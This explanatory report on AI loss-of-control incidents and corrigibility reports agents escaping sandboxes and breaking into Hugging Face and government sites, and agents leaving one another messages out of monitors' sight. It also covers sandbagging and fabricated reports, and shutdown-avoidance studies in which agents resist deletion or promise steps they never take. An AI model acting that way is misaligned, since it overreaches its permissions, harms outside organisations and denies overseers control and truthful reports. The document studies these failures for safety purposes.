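With 1,000 clean runs, graders who notice half of all dangerous events, and a test that convinces the model one time in ten that it isn't being tested, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous events is 6%, or 60,000 in a million uses. If the test never convinces the model, c is zero and even a billion clean runs set no limit. Testers usually don't know c. They can ask the model whether it thinks it is in a test, but the answer may not be reliable.

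Anthropic's incidents show how unreliable a model's writing can be as evidence of what it believes. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. The models then attacked real systems, while mostly describing the attacks as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic said its models had believed this, "arguably reasonably". In September, after more analysis, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

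Anthropic changed its mind after experiments on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Researchers restarted the model from different points in the transcript and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more readily acknowledged possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

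The reruns also cast doubt on an encouraging result. One of the models, an internal research version, had identified its target as real and stopped. In July, Anthropic thought this fitted a pattern of newer models behaving better, though it wanted more tests. When researchers reran the same situation, the model continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped in the original incident only by chance.

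Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the experiment can't show whether they would attack a real company. Anthropic says that building tests representative of a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

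### Abilities that arrived ahead of schedule

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations instead, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A government relying on that trend would not have expected this ability to exploit flaws until around November 2026.

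The case counts against the claim that dangerous development goes unnoticed, because the developer measured the ability before customers had the model, held the model back, and gave defenders a head start. The seven months matter mainly to legislators and others who plan from forecasts, who had that much less time to prepare than they would have expected.

Forecasters have generally underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, were the furthest off. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed that figure by July. AI experts did better but still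 underestimated progress. Even Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and they reached 94% by September.

Company leaders erred in the other direction and were slightly too optimistic. Mathematics is also one of the areas where AI has improved fastest, so mathematics test results probably exaggerate how far forecasters underestimated messier and more dangerous skills. Still, a forecast that is a year too slow affects detection as well as planning, because people rarely test for an ability they think is a year away.

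Anthropic tested for hacking ability and found it, but its pre-release audit of Claude Mythos 5 gave no sign that the model would use such skills so recklessly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They did so because they had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were taking. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

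OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble several times. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and going online without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to agents in the ExploitGym test, which were using an internal software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, another alert led responders to discover that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know of the message board or understand why it mattered. By 8 July, agents were online again and had found a new way to exchange messages.

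They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI, and had recognised that an autonomous AI agent system was behind it. But the company did not know who was responsible and had reported the matter to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

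OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert, caused by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, prompted an investigation. A day later investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. They compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

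Hugging Face took at most five days to notice the break-in of 11 July, and OpenAI took nine. OpenAI's delay was 55 days if counted from 26 May, by which time agents had already got online by breaking its controls. People and tools at OpenAI detected parts of the problem, and some of these people could have stopped the test. But an alert ends the detection lag only if the person who receives it understands what it means. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

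Once OpenAI understood the problem, it acted within days. It stopped the test on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models and locked away their weights. Six days later, however, it found another version still running.

### Breaches that companies found by looking back

The attack prompted both OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old records. OpenAI found that on 18 June one of its internal agents, assigned to research medical spending, had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, notes that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government after another 30 days.

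Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct how news of the breach then moved through the government. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email arrived, which was about three months after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach, and incident-reporting laws could shorten the rest of the delay.

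The government found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that OpenAI discovered on 29 September that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, including non-public historical bushfire data. This was the sixth Australian government site OpenAI had to notify. The review that found this covered 50 petabytes of records and cost more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, a hundred days would cost more than $50 million, which OpenAI can afford but a small developer probably can't.

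Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The malicious package from Mythos 5 was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the repository's automatic defences removed it. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

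In August, while gathering material for METR to review, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). In the UK AI Security Institute's slightly different case, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*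 (2026).

### Comparing the incidents

The table counts days from the start of each incident. A range means only the month is known, and an empty cell means the information is missing. The cryptocurrency payment and the grader's reports are two of the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October.

| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed | Days to detection | Days to disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
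| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 (Hugging Face); 9 (OpenAI) | 5 (the attack); 10 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face contained the attack; OpenAI stopped the test and shut down the research models |
| OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal (June) | OpenAI | 54 | 84 (to the government); at most 102 (to the public) | The agency worked on repairs; OpenAI apologised |
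| OpenAI agents accessed a New South Wales government site (June) | OpenAI | 91–120 | 94–123 | OpenAI told the state government and the national signals agency |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases (January to October) | | Months in many cases | Months in most cases | OpenAI cut off live internet access in training and tests, and extended its monitoring |
| OpenAI agent spent someone else's cryptocurrency (26 June) | OpenAI | 67–96 | About 110 | |
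| OpenAI's automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports (6 October) | | At most 10 | At most 10 | |
| Claude models broke into three organisations (earliest in April) | Anthropic | 85–114 for the earliest | 91–120 for the earliest | Anthropic stopped all hacking tests and contacted the organisations |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems (January) | Anthropic | 182–242 | 221–251 | Anthropic told those affected and searched far more transcripts |
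| Agents took unsanctioned actions in UK AI Security Institute tests | The institute | | | |
| Meta model broke into another company's systems | | | | |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems | | | | |

Most of the long delays happened even though the evidence was not very hard to find. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its April incident for about three months before noticing it, but found it within a day or so of starting to look. Routine monitoring could remove much of this delay. Forlini reports that OpenAI now monitors all its evaluations and all training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts.

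It is less comforting that so many discoveries followed from a single break-in. The victim caught it, OpenAI then went public, and that prompted Anthropic to search its records. OpenAI might have made its discovery anyway, since the alert on 19 July came from different activity. But until then neither company had been looking systematically, and Anthropic's January incident had already gone unnoticed for half a year.

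The lags appear to shrink over the year, from at least six months for the January incident to ten days or less for the October one. Better monitoring probably explains some of this, but a search that finds a January incident in August will record a lag of about seven months, and any October incident that OpenAI disclosed by mid-October must have a short lag. An October incident that takes six months to notice can't be added to the table until April 2027.

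Incidents that nobody has noticed are missing altogether. Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have failed to catch, which can also be used to estimate how many incidents a search has missed. If one search finds *a* cases, a second finds *b*, and *m* cases appear in both, the total is about *a* × *b*/*m*. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its second found four, including the same three. The estimated total is 3 × 4/3 = 4, which would mean that none remain to be found. But the method requires independent searches. AI did much of the reading in both of Anthropic's searches, so it could easily have missed the same incidents twice. The company also already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second search.

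The incidents are evidence that problems discovered late can still be corrected. Some went unnoticed for months, yet the known harm was limited and the companies could still stop the models and repair the damage. Nothing suggests that correction was about to become impossible. The agents were trying to complete their tasks, and Anthropic found no other goals in its four cases. Its models never tried to copy themselves elsewhere or to hide what they had done.

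That also makes these cases relatively easy to detect. Investigators still needed months, even though they had full records and the models had made no effort to mislead them. A model that concealed its actions would presumably take longer to catch. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that the first six cases OpenAI published included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, though these were much smaller in scale than a hidden plan.

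### Whether detection is falling behind

In December 2026, Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. Verma argued that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control, which both containment and control depend on, has not kept pace with what AI can do.

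OpenAI's experience in July supports the distinction between containing agents and controlling them. On 5 and 6 July its staff closed the escape routes they knew the agents had used. These repairs fixed particular weaknesses but did not change the agents' behaviour. Staff had not realised that the agents were cooperating and sharing what they learned, and within three days of the first repairs the agents had found another way out.

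Containment also doesn't help if an agent misuses access it is supposed to have, because an alarm that detects boundary crossings won't go off. Bhushan points out that the agents in the UK institute's test did not have to break out of anything. They could do more than the testers had meant to authorise, and he considers this much harder to catch than a break-out.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitors are more encouraging, but mixed. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic had studied in depth. But another new set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated.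 Anthropic ran these checks on incidents it already understood, so they are weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of incident.

In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

Much of today's detection depends on models writing down what they are thinking. OpenAI's investigators could see that the agent with the cryptocurrency had questioned whether it had permission to spend it, then convinced itself to do so. But Anthropic warns that models do not always write down all of their thinking. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a common view among safety researchers that the incidents are a crisis for alignment, the effort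 to make AI systems do what people intend, and that the problem will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If that happens, companies could learn much less from transcripts, even if they keep all of them.

OpenAI has conceded part of Verma's point. On 16 September it introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI also said the industry had not "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI profits from scaling up, so it has little obvious reason to exaggerate this, although it may want to appear responsible.

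Even with good detection, people have to agree on how serious an incident is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February, sets out a scale of warning levels. Several research findings that point to the same problem are enough for level 2. Level 3 requires multiple incidents in production (systems that people are using). Level 4 lists widespread production incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, among other signs. The break-ins of 2026 are hard to place on this scale because they happened during tests and training, which suggests level 2, but did measurable harm to real organisations, which is one of the signs of level 4.

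The known incidents can't show whether detection is falling behind, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed in any given month. Companies could measure the trend directly by planting known examples of misbehaviour among their transcripts, counting how many the monitors catch, and repeating the test with each new model. Anthropic took a small step in this direction by checking its monitors against its own incidents, with a sample of three.

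## What makes a dangerous course hard to reverse

OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face because they were running on machines it controlled. A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it, retrain it or restore an older version. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o because outside testers had found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

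OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-120b because it published the model's weights. People download them more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. If a tester found a serious fault, OpenAI could publish a better version, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep using it.

Even a company that fully controls its model can find it hard to switch off. Customers may depend on the model, or a rival may be ready to take the company's place. A sufficiently capable AI might also try to keep running.

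### Copies of the weights

Publishing a model's weights becomes irreversible once strangers have downloaded them, which probably takes minutes for a popular model. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when a hosting site removes the file, but nobody has a reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. To undo the release, a government would have to find and delete every copy, including those on private machines in many countries.

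Released models are also harder to keep safe. The filters that block dangerous requests are separate programs, and people who run the model themselves can leave them out. Developers can train the model to refuse such requests, but other people can train it further until it stops refusing. According to Casper and colleagues, users have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only make safeguards harder to remove.

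One precaution that holds up better after release is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite work in which such filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies, such as toxic language. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. It may not suit hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It also has to happen before training, so it can't help with a danger that people discover after release.

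The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes a lot of equipment and expertise, so the main danger comes from well-resourced groups. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of 13 H100 chips. Needing that many chips would deter many lone criminals, though some could rent them, and it would be only a minor obstacle for a state. Thirteen chips draw only about 13 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite or a power company to notice, so a government can't find copies by looking for the equipment that runs them.

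The danger a release adds depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that they are four to seven months behind in hacking skills, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months in October 2026. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May. These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

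AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If a gap of four to seven months applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026, a comparable model would be available for anyone to download between August and November. Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, so rivals may take longer to match it. But withholding a model only delays the problem, and a hospital may not be able to replace its old software in seven months.

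Open weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points could be true of different victims, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could deploy a downloaded model during an attack and few hospitals do.

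A thief who copies a closed model's weights has a reason to keep the copy private, so fewer people get it than after a public release. The police could in principle seize it, but they could never be sure they had found every duplicate. The company also might not know about the theft, because it still has the original.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, in which developers put questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" on its answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them,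 and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. Once the team had these examples, it no longer needed o1. Switching off a teacher therefore prevents new distillation but doesn't affect the students it has already helped to train.

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models through millions of requests, and called distillation the core of these companies' AI development. They also said Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

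Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model on 16 July (Tunguz, 2026). If Kimi K3 acquired some of Fable 5's abilities, it took at most 37 days for them to reach a model that nobody can recall, even though the American government had made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks of that time.

At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release those models until August and September 2025. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory's exact lists of models, though it doesn't refute the general accusation.

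People also disagree about how much distillation achieves. AsiaOne's article says it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The surest way to settle this would be to retrain the same Chinese model without the American models' answers and compare the results, but no company has much reason to pay for that test.

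A legal remedy looks distant. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete. The three agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. These measures can slow distillation, but a company that sells access to a good model can't fully prevent customers from training their own models on its answers.

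### Methods that people already know

A published method spreads at least as easily as published weights. The Shanghai researchers described how they built their training examples, and a later ban could not make readers forget it. Rivals can also rediscover a secret method, particularly if they know that something similar works. Barnett found that small experiments are often sufficient, so a modest laboratory could probably rediscover many such methods.

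Skills fade when nobody uses them. Papers leave out much of what engineers learn on the job, such as which faults to expect in a training run on 100,000 chips and how to spot them early. If all large training runs stopped for ten years, many of these engineers would retire or move to other work, and a new team would have to repeat some of their mistakes. Nobody knows how long relearning would take, because frontier AI development has never stopped.

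AI could remove even this partial protection. If a model can do AI research, its weights preserve the skill, and a copy will work as well in ten years as it does today. A pause would therefore erode know-how more effectively if it began before such models existed, or at least before anyone published one.

Casper and colleagues argue that people need openness about research, methods and evaluations to learn how to manage the risks of open-weight models. A government that classified all such work would slow down the people who develop safeguards along with everyone else.

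### Dependence and money

Dependence on AI develops over months or years. A company might first use AI alongside its staff, then hire fewer people, and later redesign the work so that people can no longer do it at the necessary speed. Switching off the AI would at first slow the company for a few days, but after the redesign the company would have to recruit and train people for jobs that no longer exist. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside warned in 2023 that competition would push companies to automate human labour, possibly leading to mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems.

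That was a forecast. If organisations adopt AI slowly, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, they will probably come to depend on it slowly too. AI companies may be an exception. At Anthropic, AI already writes more than 80% of approved code. If a shared fault forced the company to withdraw all its models, its engineers would have to find and repair the fault without their main tool.

It's easier to give up one model than to give up AI. When OpenAI restored the older version of GPT-4o, its customers still had a chatbot. A business whose supplier withdraws a faulty model can usually switch to another, though it may have to rewrite some software and accept worse results. Switching doesn't help if all the leading models have the same fault, for instance because their developers use similar training methods. The business then needs a way to work without AI, which costs much less to maintain while its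 staff still remember how than to rebuild later.

People who would lose money from a correction have a reason to lobby against it and to doubt the evidence for it. Investors who paid for a data centre get their money back only if its chips keep bringing in revenue, and employees with shares in an AI company would lose savings if it stopped developing new models.

Correction is still possible. A government can overrule shareholders, as the American government did when it made Anthropic withdraw the two models in June. Financial stakes mainly slow the response, because they give powerful people a reason to demand more proof, and copies can spread while officials look for it.

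### Stopping alone

Suppose a developer realises that its next model would be dangerous, and stops. If its nearest competitor is three months behind and carries on, the first developer loses its lead and the world gets a similar model three months later, perhaps from a less careful company. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such competitive pressure can lead companies and states to deploy unsafe AI even though this is in nobody's interest.

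Goodwill is unlikely to solve the problem if many developers are close to the frontier. Suppose there are six, and each has an independent 80% chance of stopping. The chance that all six stop is 0.8^6, or about 26%. In practice, their decisions would influence one another. If one company stopped, that might convince the others that the danger is real, or it might tempt them to take its customers.

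A leading company achieves more by stopping alone if its followers depend on it. The Shanghai researchers cautioned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models have kept up, a leading American company that stopped improving its public models would also slow its Chinese competitors. If distillation is only one factor, as others argue, those competitors would probably overtake it after a few months.

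Competition also affects decisions to publish weights. A developer can assess a planned release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond existing models and other technologies. This makes sense for a single decision, since a model adds little risk if anyone can already download an equally capable one. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases add up. If each release raises the total risk by 7%, ten releases roughly double it, even though no single developer added much. Because nobody can recall earlier releases, the baseline risk for judging the next one never goes back down.

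Common rules can relieve this pressure because a company loses less by stopping if its competitors must stop too. So far, these rules cover reversible cases better than irreversible ones. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of hacking risks in certain closed models but not in open-weight models. Applying such rules to secret projects also requires verification, which remains weak at small sites.

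### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

Staying on is usually useful to an AI with a goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't value its own existence. The same is true of an AI whose goal is to prove theorems or cure a disease.

An AI agent with the wrong goal also has a reason to keep that goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that maximises some quantity U, although its programmers meant it to maximise something else. If they correct the mistake, the agent will produce less U, so the correction is a loss by the standard of its current goal. This is true even if the agent fully understands that its programmers made a mistake.

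Soares and colleagues call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with correction. It has to tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. When it modifies itself or builds other AI systems, it must preserve people's ability to correct it.

An obvious way to get such an AI is to reward it for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 from its normal work if nobody presses the button, and a reward of c if somebody presses it and the agent shuts down. The chance of a press is 50%. At a cost of 1 to its work, the agent can deceive its programmers and reduce that chance to 10%. The two options are worth:

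honest: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c

deceptive: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

The agent does better by deceiving its programmers than by being honest if c is below 7.75. Suppose it can also give up the same amount of value to behave alarmingly and raise the chance that they press the button to 90%. The expected value of doing so is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is better than honesty if c is above 10.25. The agent therefore leaves its programmers' decision alone only if the reward c is between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of both results.

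The safe range also shrinks as the agent gets better at manipulation. If the agent loses nothing by deceiving or alarming people, c has to be exactly 10, the value the agent expects from carrying on. Programmers would have to calculate this number for an agent whose plans they may not understand. Even if they succeed, the agent is indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

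Programmers could penalize deception, but Soares and colleagues think the agent would then look for ways to mislead people that the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that has no reason to mislead people. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggested a different solution, in which the AI wants what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. The AI can either act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off.

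Suppose an AI assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The AI therefore has an incentive to keep the off switch working, since the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

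Real overseers make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If the human errs 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4, still twice as much as acting immediately. At 40% the two are worth the same, and above that the AI serves the human better by ignoring the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

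The threshold depends on how sure the AI is. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, it has a reason to defer only if:

e < 1 − p

In this example, the AI has reason to defer only if the human is wrong less often than the AI expects to be. If the AI is 99% sure, the human can be wrong at most one time in a hundred. Developers are trying to build AI that is right more often than people, so its reason to defer will weaken as they succeed, unless it remains uncertain about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a fallible human who tells the AI their preferences. The AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, so the paper warns against building AI on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

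The AI will defer to a much less reliable overseer if a mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to an action being worth +10 and a 1% probability to it being worth −500. Acting at once has an expected value of 4.9. Waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 9.9 − 14.9e, where e is the probability that the human is wrong, so waiting is better even if the human is wrong a third of the time.

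In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a sceptical review of such arguments, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that a request to shut down is itself evidence that something may be badly wrong, so an AI that cares about the outcome should take it seriously. He compares this with a dog that wants to eat something it found in the street but drops it when its owner asks. In his view, these arguments show at most that an AI would rather keep running if nobody objected, not that it would cause a catastrophe after people had urgently told it to stop. An AI may also have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them.

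These replies work only if developers have given the AI roughly the right goals. Soares and colleagues had already imagined an AI that is unsure what satisfies people and tries to find out. If its developers define satisfaction badly, the AI might study which drugs produce the most satisfaction and resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty would lead it to learn more about what satisfies people, but not to let its developers correct the definition. The off-switch game is therefore most reassuring about an AI that already aims to serve people's interests, and less so about the kind developers most need to switch off.

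Making an AI indifferent to shutdown can also make it less useful. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in a grid game without preferring long games to short ones. The agents came close to having no preference. But an agent with no preference will often choose the short game even if the long one offers far more coins. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and doubts that the existing arguments justify a high one.

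### What shutdown experiments have found

Current AI models sometimes avoid shutdown in tests, and researchers disagree about why. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs.

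When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they added that this instruction took priority over all others. A team at Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions further and eliminated the behaviour in all three models it tested, even when it told them that a better system would replace them. These results suggest that the models had conflicting instructions and prioritised finishing the task.

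People who worry that AI will resist shutdown can reply that the theory does not assume a survival instinct. It predicts that an AI will avoid shutdown in order to finish its task, as the models did. But if a clear instruction can override this tendency, it is much easier to correct than the theory suggests. How well this correction works then depends largely on whether developers can anticipate every situation that calls for such an instruction.

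*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from November 2026, found some evidence for both explanations. It tested 15 models in 142 simulated situations. In each, a person gave an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, hand over its work to a replacement or report its own fault. Zhang and colleagues defined self-preservation as any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the motive. They found it in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these cases, the step the person needed never happened.

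The agents cited their own fate in 37% of the cases, their task in 30% and other people in 19%. Stated reasons can be misleading, so the researchers also varied the situations. Agents deliberately answered wrongly in 24% of runs when a high test score would lead to their deletion and replacement, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. This difference looks like concern for themselves. Agents also resisted deleting themselves more often when their memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes (54% of runs) than when nothing else was at stake (10%). A second copy at the clinic would have given both its staff and the agent less reason to resist.

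Some agents also protect other AI systems. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of this "peer preservation". The study suggests that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

These percentages don't predict how often agents will resist in ordinary use. Most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios combined several pressures, such as permanent deletion and little chance that anyone would check. The simulated person also fell silent after handing over the decision, while a real manager would probably ask why the agent was still running. Some of the cases counted as resistance are mild or debatable. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 often handed the decision back to the person, which the researchers counted as delay but many managers would welcome. Two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers could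 read thought that almost every scenario was a test, though they still showed self-preservation.

The study does suggest how to make correction easier. When an agent had to carry out the step itself, it blocked the outcome in 82% of self-preservation cases, often by agreeing and then doing nothing. It blocked the outcome in fewer than half when the step would happen unless it interfered. Restricting agents instead of deleting them cut the share of runs in which they blocked the outcome from 24% to 12%. People also have to check what the agent did, because in 35% of self-preservation cases it promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have done something it hadn't.

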